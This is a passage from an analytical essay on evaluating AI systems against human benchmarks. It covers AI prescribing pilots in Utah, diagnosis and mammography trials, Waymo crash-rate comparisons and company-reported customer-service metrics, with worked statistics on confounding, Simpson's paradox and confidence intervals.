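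Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study, co-written by two of the company's leaders, that did part of this. The study compared the AI with clinicians on 500 urgent-care consultations, none of which was a routine renewal. When the two sides gave different diagnoses, experts judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1 per cent of cases. Treatment plans "aligned" in 99.2 per cent of consultations, but the leading diagnoses matched in only 81 per cent, so at least 18 per cent of consultations had different leading diagnoses and still counted as having aligned plans.

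Agreement can still serve as a safeguard. Utah has also approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams to new patients, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports the company's figure of more than 96 per cent agreement with clinicians. For pilots of this kind, the state requires at least 95 per cent agreement and no missed safety stops before it relaxes the checks. The Doctronic agreement lists the agreement rate as a benchmark but sets no pass mark, and 91 per cent would have fallen short of the 95 per cent requirement. Such a rule keeps the checks on a system that doctors often overrule, but it would also keep them on a system that was better than its reviewers on one request in ten.

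Agreement with a careful reviewer doesn't show how the AI compares with the way patients normally get refills. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that each renewal needs a clinical reassessment. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The board and Doctronic may both be right, since a reassessment can be good practice that busy clinics skip. The state could compare Doctronic with usual care by randomly assigning patients to one or the other and counting missed doses, harmful drug combinations and hospital visits. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety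 incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefit, because most outcome measures were due in later phases.

### Doctors without their usual resources

Microsoft avoided the problem of shared mistakes by using cases with known answers. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. The doctor or AI starts with a short description of the patient, asks questions, orders tests that each have a price, and then gives a final diagnosis. One language model has the case file and reveals findings only on request, and another marks the final diagnosis against the published one.

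Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading theory and one who tracks the cost. Running on OpenAI's o3, it diagnosed 80 per cent of cases correctly at an average cost of $2,396 per case, and 85.5 per cent when it could spend more. The 21 human doctors, who had between 5 and 20 years of experience, averaged 20 per cent at $2,963. o3 alone scored 78.6 per cent at $7,850, so the panel's main benefit was lower cost.

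The doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI. In the blog post *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft says it wanted a fair comparison with "raw human performance". Another reason to rule out search engines is that they could turn up the answers, which the journal has published with the cases.

Critics object that no doctor practises medicine under these restrictions. A family doctor with a baffling case looks things up, rings a colleague or refers the patient to a specialist. Microsoft acknowledges this, but replies that no single doctor could cover the whole range of these cases, whereas the AI combines a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth. This is a good argument about the AI's knowledge, but it doesn't help a hospital, which would send the patient to a specialist rather than to a generalist working without help.

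An earlier experiment at Google shows roughly how much the restriction might matter. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues asked clinicians to list up to ten possible diagnoses for cases from the same journal. Their lists included the correct diagnosis 36.1 per cent of the time when they worked unaided, 44.4 per cent when they could use search engines and standard references, and 51.7 per cent when they also had Google's model. The model alone scored 59.1 per cent. If references added a similar 8 points for Microsoft's doctors, they would still score far below 80 per cent, so the ban on resources probably explains only part of the gap.

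The choice of doctors and cases is probably the more serious limitation. All the doctors were generalists, and the journal publishes these cases because they are unusual. None of the patients was healthy, so the study can't show how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold.

### Breast screening with and without AI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared AI-supported screening with usual care in more than 105,000 Swedish women enrolled between April 2021 and December 2022. Usual care in Sweden is double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. In the AI arm, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas, and they decided which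 women to call back for more tests.

A radiologist looked at every mammogram in both arms of MASAI, so the trial tested AI used with radiologists, not AI alone. It can't show what would happen if the software read the low-risk mammograms by itself, which a health service short of radiologists might want it to do.

The first four rows below come from the 2025 report by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues on the trial's screening results. The last row comes from the follow-up by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

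| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Radiologists using AI did 44 per cent less reading and found 29 per cent more cancers, with hardly any more false alarms. The reduction in reading depends on what usual care is locally. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, this process would not reduce the number of readings.

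The 29 per cent increase in detection doesn't show that more women benefited, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. A woman whose screening finds one may have unnecessary surgery, a harm called overdiagnosis, but her case still raises the detection rate.

The last row of the table counts interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Either screening missed them or they grew quickly, and they tend to be more dangerous. Their rate should fall if AI helps to find harmful cancers, but not if it only adds harmless ones.

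The AI arm had 76 more cancers detected at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the AI arm would have had roughly 17 interval cancers instead of 82, so most of the extra cancers were slower-growing. These slower cancers may have been harmless, or radiologists may have found them one screening round early, which can make treatment easier. The next round should help to distinguish these possibilities, because the AI arm should have fewer cancers left to find if these were found early.

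Even the fall of 11 could be due to chance. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20 per cent, and AI-supported screening met it because 1.18 is below 1.20, but this doesn't show that AI-supported screening prevents interval cancers. Interval cancers of the more aggressive types fell from 59 to 43, which is encouraging, though the numbers are small.

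Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 per cent in the AI arm and 73.8 per cent in the other arm. Like the detection rate, sensitivity is inflated by any overdiagnosed cancers among the extra detections. If the AI arm had still had 82 interval cancers but had detected only 262 cancers, as the other arm did, its sensitivity would have been 76.2 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra detections.

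### Conversational agents against usual care

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a report for the doctor. PreA does a larger share of the work than the software in MASAI, which did not interact with patients. The trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in 24 fields at two medical centres. Patients used PreA alone, used it with help from staff, or saw the specialist without it.

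Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average when patients had used PreA on their own, 29 per cent less than the 4.41 minutes without it. Patients found it easier to communicate with the doctor (3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44), and doctors rated the coordination of care much higher (3.69, compared with 1.73). Help from staff made no clear difference, which suggests that a hospital could let patients use the chatbot by themselves.

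Comparing PreA with usual care is a sound way to decide whether to add it to these clinics. It doesn't show that PreA takes a better history than a nurse would, because no arm had a nurse doing the same interview. The doctors' ratings also partly reflect that one group received a report and the other didn't. A consultation that is 76 seconds shorter helps shorten the queue, but it benefits the patient only if the diagnosis and treatment are at least as good. To measure those, a trial would need to follow patients after the consultation.

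A much smaller trial did measure health. In 2023, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues reported randomly assigning 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to a voice agent for managing insulin or to usual care for eight weeks. The agent asked for each day's blood sugar and insulin, then told the patient how to adjust the dose under a protocol that a clinician had set. The median time to reach the right dose was 15 days with the agent and more than 56 days, the length of the trial, in usual care. Thirteen of the 16 patients with the agent got their blood sugar under control, compared with four of 16 in usual care.

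The trial had only 32 people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and the agent was far simpler than current ones. Much of the agent's advantage probably came from checking in every day, which a busy clinic can't do. A clinic replacing its present service would still benefit from this, but the trial can't show that software chooses doses better than a nurse who phones every day.

### What other fields can borrow

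The most useful thing the MASAI researchers did was decide early what would count as success. Their registered primary outcome was the interval cancer rate, which took years to collect. The attractive detection figures were secondary results and came out first. Without that commitment, the researchers could have stopped after reporting that 29 per cent more cancers were detected. The broadband company can do the same on a smaller scale by publishing a dated plan that names the main outcome and when it will be counted, or at least by giving the plan to someone outside the project.

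It also has an equivalent of an interval cancer, a billing problem that the agent marks as solved but that reappears on a later bill. A count of resolved calls would miss these problems. To measure what customers experience, the company could check in both arms whether the bill was right two months later and how many times the customer had to call.

A margin is easier to judge as a number of people than as a percentage. Because interval cancers are rare, MASAI's 20 per cent margin allowed only about 35 more of them per 100,000 women screened.

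Medical trials also include checks for harm while they are running. The MASAI team planned a safety analysis after about 80,000 women had enrolled, with a minimum detection rate of 3 per 1,000 in the AI arm. In pilots that start new treatments, Utah's rules require the company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and a doctor must then go back to reviewing every prescription. For the broadband company, a comparable harm would be a disconnected medical alarm. Before launch, the company needs to decide who looks for such cases, how many would stop the trial, and whether enough staff are on duty to take the calls if the trial stops.

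## Driverless cars and the constructed human benchmark

Unlike the Swedish screening researchers, people who study driverless cars can't assign cases at random, so they construct the human benchmark from crash and mileage records. The calculation needs only four counts:

Reduction = 1 − (driverless crashes / driverless miles) / (human crashes / human miles)

Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, using the method described in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation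 Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues), a collaboration between Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, uses insurance claims.

| Study | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crashes with any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Waymo | Same | Crashes that set off an airbag | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
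| Waymo | Same | Crashes with serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, to December 2024 | Crashes serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | 0.36 | About 3 | 88% |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | Same | Injury claims | 0.08 | About 1 | 92% |

(The human claim rates are worked back from the reductions.)

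All three studies find that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. The size of the difference depends on how well the researchers matched the human figures to Waymo's.

### Counting the same crashes

Companies have to report crashes involving their driverless cars to the federal road-safety regulator, and until June 2025 this rule covered almost any contact. Teoh and colleagues found a report of a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. In 41 per cent of the collisions Waymo has reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage.

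Comparing Waymo's crash reports directly with police reports of human drivers' crashes would make Waymo look far worse than it is. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) counted 648 reported Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million. Human drivers have 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so a direct comparison would suggest that Waymo's cars crash 38 per cent more often.

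Waymo compares only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, which both sets of records identify fairly reliably. Teoh and colleagues instead removed the trivial crashes by hand. They merged duplicates among 1,692 federal records from all companies, which left 977 incidents, and dropped those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They judged that 22 per cent would, or might, have been reported.

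Ignoring **unreported human crashes** also makes Waymo look worse by comparison. According to a federal estimate, the police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes. Waymo therefore divides the recorded human rate by 0.68, the share that is reported, which raises the rate by 47 per cent. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82.

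The 32 per cent is a national figure, and Waymo acknowledges that it may not fit every city. If people in Waymo's cities report more of their crashes than the national figure implies, the correction is too large and favours the company. But Waymo doesn't apply the correction to airbag crashes and finds the same 82 per cent reduction, so its result doesn't depend heavily on the 32 per cent.

The human benchmark also depends on whether analysts count **crashes or crashed vehicles**. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless fleet's record corresponds to the second figure, because its crashes usually involve only one of its own cars. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using 1.9 as the benchmark would make driverless cars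 look nearly twice as bad relative to human drivers as using 3.3 would.

### Matching the miles

Waymo's mileage comes from its own records, while human mileage comes from official traffic estimates. If the estimate of human miles is too high, the human crash rate comes out too low, which is unfair to Waymo. Overstating Waymo's miles would favour Waymo.

The human crash rate depends heavily on where the miles are driven. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo operates mainly in dense cities, where crashes are more frequent, so a national average would probably understate the human crash rate there and make Waymo look worse by comparison.

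The same problem arises within a city. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and drive equally in both, for an average of 4. If a driverless fleet does 80 per cent of its driving in the centre, human drivers on the same streets would have

0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 crashes per million miles

A fleet with 2 crashes per million miles has a crash rate 50 per cent below the city average but 62 per cent below that of people driving where it drives. Waymo weights its human benchmark by the miles its cars drive in each small area. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas without weighting, which probably makes the comparison less favourable to Waymo.

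This may be one reason why the two disagree about San Francisco. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes there than human drivers, whereas Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The studies also cover different years and outcomes, and many Californian crash records lacked coordinates, so Teoh and colleagues had to match them to the area by place name. The disagreement matters because San Francisco accounts for 30 per cent of Waymo's miles but 59 per cent of the 841 injury crashes that the company estimates it has avoided.

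Road type is easier to handle. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including human freeway driving would lower the benchmark crash rate and make Waymo look worse. Both Waymo and IIHS exclude freeways.

Neither corrects for **time of day**, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night. If Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at night than human drivers do, which seems likely for a taxi service, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage. Weather could have the opposite effect, because a company that parks its fleet during storms avoids some of the most dangerous miles in the human benchmark.

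### The car, its passengers and the question of blame

Waymo's cars are newer than the average car on the road, and newer cars have better safety equipment, so an uncorrected comparison would attribute some of the benefit of that equipment to the software. Di Lillo and colleagues added a second benchmark, drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Against these drivers, the reduction in property damage claims was 86 per cent instead of 88, and the reduction in injury claims was 90 per cent instead of 92. Vehicle age therefore explains very little of Waymo's lead.

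Empty cars are a bigger problem, because a taxi on its way to collect someone has nobody inside to get hurt, so the same collision is less likely to count as an injury crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares federal reports on automated driving systems (ADS) with a national sample of human crashes. About half of the driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was injured in 14 per cent of the crashes with an empty car, 44 per cent of those with passengers and 66 per cent of the human crashes. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity.

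Whether to correct for the number of people in the car depends on the question. Fewer occupants mean fewer injuries, so a city counting injuries should not correct for this, but anyone comparing driving skill should. The airbag figures help with that comparison too, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

Both Waymo and IIHS count all crashes regardless of **fault**. Dropping the crashes that weren't Waymo's fault while keeping all the human ones would make Waymo look much safer than it is. Dropping them on both sides would hide some bad driving, such as braking so sharply that other drivers can't stop in time. But counting every crash includes those that even a perfect driver couldn't have avoided, which pulls the measured reduction towards zero. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers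 did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often.

The overall estimates of the reduction range from 68 to 92 per cent partly because the studies count different crashes. IIHS's total includes many fairly minor crashes that other drivers caused. The insurance study leaves out many of these because it counts third-party claims, which people mostly file when they blame the insured driver. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's 82 per cent.

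A rough recalculation shows how far Waymo's own figure depends on these choices.

| Change to Waymo's calculation | Waymo | Humans | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported human crashes | 0.67 | 2.56 | 74% |
| San Francisco left out | 0.67 | 2.49 | 73% |
| Injuries as frequent as if every Waymo carried passengers | 1.04 | 3.77 | 72% |
| All three changes | 1.05 | 1.69 | 38% |

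The last row is far too harsh on Waymo, since people do leave some injury crashes unreported, yet Waymo still does better. That it does better is much more certain than the figure of 82 per cent.

### How independent the confirmation is

Teoh and colleagues chose their own outcome, collected their own human data and judged the crashes themselves, so their agreement with Waymo on injuries is real support for its findings. They had to take the driverless mileage from Waymo, but this is a minor weakness, because if its cars were no better than human drivers, Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than threefold to produce a 68 per cent lead.

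They also relied on crash descriptions written by the companies. Jang had a language model judge the federal reports by a similar standard. Of the crashes where the report named a police agency in a separate field, the model marked 46 per cent as not worth reporting to police because the written description never mentioned the police. Human readers could make the same mistake, which would favour Waymo. According to Jang, police were involved in 16 per cent of the incidents that IIHS coded as not reportable. If all of these belonged in the count and Waymo had a proportional share of them, Waymo's rate would rise from 1.28 to about 2.0 per million miles, half the human rate instead of a third. That estimate is probably too high, because bystanders may well call the police about a driverless car when they wouldn't for an ordinary one.

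The insurance study has less independent authorship, but it avoids this problem because people outside the company file the claims and have good reason to do so.

Jang's main comparison is of the share of crashes of each type, so it doesn't require mileage. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones (between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large, depending on the definitions), and so did single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times). In rear-end collisions, the driverless car was behind about 12 times for every 100 times it was in front. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, since every such collision has one driver behind and one in front. IIHS's figures imply a similar ratio of 9 to 60, or 15 to 100.

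The share of each crash type can't show who crashes more, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same shares. But the pattern fits Waymo's breakdown, in which intersection injury crashes fell by 96 per cent, single-vehicle injury crashes by 97 per cent and rear-end injury crashes by only 48 per cent. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because all of these analyses draw on the same federal reports.

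### What two claims in 25 million miles can show

The 92 per cent reduction in injury claims comes from just two Waymo claims in 25.3 million miles, a rate of 0.08 per million. With slightly different luck there might have been none, or five. If claims are independent of one another, their number follows the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of seeing k events when the true average is μ is

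P(k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

The upper end of the 95 per cent interval is the average at which a count as low as two would have only a 2.5 per cent chance:

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 7.22

The lower end is the average at which a count as high as two would have a 2.5 per cent chance:

1 − e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 0.24

Two injury claims in 25.3 million miles give an interval of about 0.01 to 0.29 claims per million miles. Human drivers have about 1 per million, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 71 to 99 per cent. Two claims are enough to show that Waymo has fewer injury claims than human drivers, but not whether its rate is closer to a third of theirs or a hundredth.

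The interval narrows as the number of crashes increases. Waymo's estimate, based on about 183 injury crashes, has an interval of 79 to 85 per cent for the reduction, while the IIHS estimate, based on 64 police-reportable crashes, has one of 60 to 76 per cent. These intervals account only for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, not for errors in the benchmark. Leaving out just San Francisco moves Waymo's result outside its interval.

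The 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. Waymo classifies severity from police reports and marks it as unknown when it can't get a report in time. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90 per cent.

**Deaths** are rarer still, at about 1.3 for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, or about 3.5 in 271 million miles. By the rule of three, even a record of no deaths over that distance would only rule out rates above 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely below the human rate. If driverless cars halved the death rate, they would need to drive about 1.2 billion miles to show it, with 8 deaths where human driving would have led to 16. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough and publishes no separate figure for deaths.

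Deaths may fall by more than the 82 per cent found for injuries, because speeding, drink-driving and phone use are leading causes of fatal crashes, and Waymo's cars avoid all three. Waymo has also replayed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But replaying human crashes can't reveal crashes that only software would cause, so the simulation doesn't give an overall death rate.

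### Better than an average that includes drunk drivers

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* accepts IIHS's results but calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. A sober, attentive driver would do better than the human average. The chief executive of GHSA, the association of state road-safety officials, makes the opposite complaint in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, arguing that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

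Waymo replies that the average driver is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on the roads as they are now. It also points out, correctly, that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober drivers without knowing how many miles they drive. A rough bound is still possible. If impaired and inattentive drivers caused half of human drivers' injury crashes while driving no miles, an assumption chosen to be hard on Waymo, the rate for everyone else would be about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 64 per cent lower. To match it, careful drivers would need an injury crash rate 82 per cent below the average.

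Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared driverless cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's cars had a lower crash rate than the Uber drivers, and those of Cruise, a rival company, had a higher one, but Chen and Shladover considered the samples too small for a conclusion. Their data end in August 2023, when Waymo had driven a tiny fraction of its present mileage. Repeating the comparison with current data would be very useful, because many of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have called an Uber.

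Others would have walked or taken a bus, which is far safer than any car. This affects the count of avoided crashes. On Waymo's figures, its cars can drive 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replace before injury crashes increase (3.77/0.67). Waymo instead says on its website that total driving would have to rise by over 80 per cent, which doesn't follow from its figures. A Waymo trip that replaces a walk replaces no driving, so it can only add crashes. The figure of 841 avoided crashes is therefore an estimate of how many more crashes there would have been if human drivers had covered all of Waymo's miles, including those its cars drive empty.

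Crash counts also leave out some harm. Streetsblog mentions robotaxis that stop in cycle lanes, pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, crash counts will not include the death.

### Remote staff and unfamiliar roads

Waymo's software can ask a person in a control centre for help when it doesn't understand a situation. In the terms used for call centres, the crash comparison therefore tests a combination, although only the software drives. Some critics conclude that the company is really testing humans with software. This does little to weaken the comparison, because passengers and other road users encounter the whole system, staff included. However, the result can't be used to predict how the same cars would perform with no remote staff, or with so many cars per person that requests had to wait.

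The limits on where the results apply are more serious. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they repeatedly drove into active construction zones. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

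This doesn't contradict the 82 per cent, which covers only ordinary streets, but it shows that a good record on those streets is little evidence of safety on a different kind of road. Waymo's researchers had prepared for a separate comparison by calculating human crash rates for freeways and other streets in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), but Waymo still had too few freeway miles to use them. The regulator acted on construction-zone incidents, and crash rates don't count a car that drives into a work zone without hitting anything.

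New cities pose a similar problem. Jang's pricing study estimates how much weight an insurer should give to a city's own Waymo record and how much to the record elsewhere. In its simplest form, the estimate is

Estimate for a city = Z × (city's own record) + (1 − Z) × (average across cities)

Z, the weight given to a city's own record, runs from 0, when that record is too thin to use, to 1, when it is enough by itself. For the four cities Jang studied, Z was between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half the weight went to the average. A city where Waymo has never driven has a Z of 0, so its estimate depends entirely on the average, which comes from places with hardly any snow. Each software update also changes the driver. Jang therefore treats software versions separately, whereas Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions.

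### Companies that publish no mileage

IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's vehicles and 10 involving those of Zoox, another robotaxi company. Nobody can tell whether either company's vehicles were safe without knowing how far they drove. Ten crashes would be a quarter of the human rate over 10 million miles, but two and a half times the human rate over 1 million. Companies have to report their crashes to the federal regulator but not their miles, and Waymo is the only one that publishes enough mileage data for a comparison.

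The good results come from Waymo and therefore shouldn't be generalized to all driverless cars. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish its mileage, so the published evidence may well come from the safest fleet. An analyst who filters the federal data for crashes with no operator could also mistake Waymo's record for the whole industry's, because Waymo reports its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise reported a remote one. When Jang applied this filter, 455 of the 456 crashes were Waymo's.

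Teoh and colleagues say that reading every crash description by hand can't continue as fleets grow. Since June 2025, the federal threshold for reporting minor damage has been closer to the police threshold, which should reduce the work. Requiring every operator to report its driverless miles by city and road type would help more, because regulators could then calculate each company's crash rate without relying on companies to volunteer their mileage.

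## What company records can and cannot show

Police forces and insurers also record Waymo's crashes, so outsiders can check the company's figures. Most other claims that an AI agent works rest on the company's own records, usually of the share of cases resolved, handling time or customer satisfaction. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) is a typical headline. L'Oréal's human advisers use the AI tools, so the 64 per cent figure can't show how an agent would perform without the advisers.

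The marketing company Centerfield compares an AI agent with its staff in *How Agentic AI Expands Access, Coverage, and Conversion*, which covers 72,767 calls about car insurance in May and June 2026. It reports that the AI and the staff were "on par" in the share of callers they transferred and the share who bought, and that the AI's calls cost about 83 per cent less. It gives neither the rates nor the rule for assigning calls to the AI. That rule matters because the AI handles only 16 per cent of the company's car-insurance calls. If those callers were the readiest to buy, equal purchase rates would mean that the AI was worse at selling than the staff.

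### How the AI gets the easier cases

When a phone menu sends simple requests to the AI agent, the agent gets easier cases than the staff do. Escalation can widen this difference. If the log lists each case under whoever finished it, the hard cases that the agent passes on count only in the staff's results.

Suppose the broadband company's agent and staff handle 1,000 cases each.

| Cases | AI handled | AI resolved | Humans handled | Humans resolved |
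|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 720 (90%) | 200 | 190 (95%) |
| Hard | 200 | 80 (40%) | 800 | 400 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 1,000 | 590 (59%) |

The staff do better on easy cases and on hard ones, yet their overall rate is 21 points lower. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The usual remedy is standardisation, which applies the same mix of cases to both sides:

Standardised rate = w(easy) × rate on easy cases + w(hard) × rate on hard cases

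The weights w are the shares of easy and hard cases in the chosen mix, and they add up to 1. With more than two kinds of case, the formula has one term for each kind. The 2,000 cases together are half easy and half hard, so the AI's standardised rate is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65 per cent, and the staff's is 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 50 = 72.5 per cent.

An even mix isn't the only reasonable choice.

| Mix of cases | AI | Humans | AI's shortfall |
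|---|---|---|---|
| Half easy, half hard | 65% | 72.5% | 7.5 points |
| The AI's present mix (80% easy) | 80% | 86% | 6 points |
| The staff's present mix (20% easy) | 50% | 59% | 9 points |

A company deciding whether the agent should keep its current cases needs to weight the results by the mix of cases the agent handles now. If it also wants to give the agent the staff's cases, it needs to weight the results for those by the staff's mix. Waymo's analysts similarly weight human crash rates by where its cars drive.

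Standardisation corrects only for recorded differences. Suppose the "hard" label covers both awkward and nearly hopeless cases, and the agent's 200 hard cases are all awkward. The staff's 800 hard cases are split evenly, and they resolve 80 per cent of the awkward ones and 20 per cent of the nearly hopeless ones. Their average on hard cases is 50 per cent, so the agent, at 40 per cent, seems to be 10 points behind. On awkward cases, it is 40 points behind.

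The timing of difficulty labels also matters. If staff label a case as hard only after struggling with it, or the software labels every escalation as hard, the label partly records how the case went. The company should sort cases by what it knew before anyone answered, such as the customer's first message and account history.

### What counts as resolved, and what it costs

Even a company with an even mix of cases can measure the wrong thing. Call centres often report **containment**, the share of contacts that end without reaching a person. Suppose 1,000 customers reach the agent and it passes 300 to staff. Of the other 700, 520 get their problem fixed and 180 give up. Containment is 70 per cent, and if every contained call is logged as resolved, the recorded resolution rate is also 70 per cent. If the company counts only fixed problems but leaves out the 300 calls passed to staff, the rate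 is 520/700, or 74 per cent. The agent solved the problem for 520 of the 1,000 customers, or 52 per cent.

Customers who give up also lower the average handling time, which makes the agent look faster. If about a quarter of customers leave after one minute and the successful calls take five, the average is about four minutes. The average would be even lower if the agent drove those customers away sooner.

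**Repeat contacts** can distort the agent's share of the work when the log counts each one as a new case. Suppose the agent and the staff each serve 500 customers, and the agent needs two chats to solve a problem that staff solve in one. The agent then handles 1,000 of the 1,500 chats, so the company could announce that AI handles two-thirds of its chats, although it serves only half of the customers. To avoid this, the company has to track problems rather than chats, and include customers who try again by phone or email.

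**Satisfaction surveys** usually reach only some customers, and fewer reply. If 600 of 1,000 customers are satisfied and 60 of them answer, but only 10 of the 400 dissatisfied customers do, the survey will show 86 per cent satisfaction instead of 60. The distortion is worse if the survey appears only at the end of a completed chat, because people who left earlier never see it. The company can phone a random sample of the customers served by the AI agent and of those served by humans, and keep trying those who don't answer.

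Logs can also make the agent look cheaper than it is by leaving out **staff time on escalated cases**:

Cost per call = cost of the agent + share escalated × cost of staff time on an escalated call

If the agent costs £0.50 a call and a member of staff costs £5, the agent seems to save 90 per cent. If 30 per cent of calls are escalated to staff, the average cost per call is £0.50 + 0.3 × £5 = £2.00, a saving of 60 per cent. If staff time on each escalated call costs £6 because customers have to explain everything again, the saving falls to 54 per cent.

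### Klarna's assistant

The Swedish payments company Klarna made some of the best-known claims of this kind in February 2024, a month after its AI assistant went live. According to the announcement in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna also said that customer satisfaction was on par with human agents, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 per cent, and customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million improvement.

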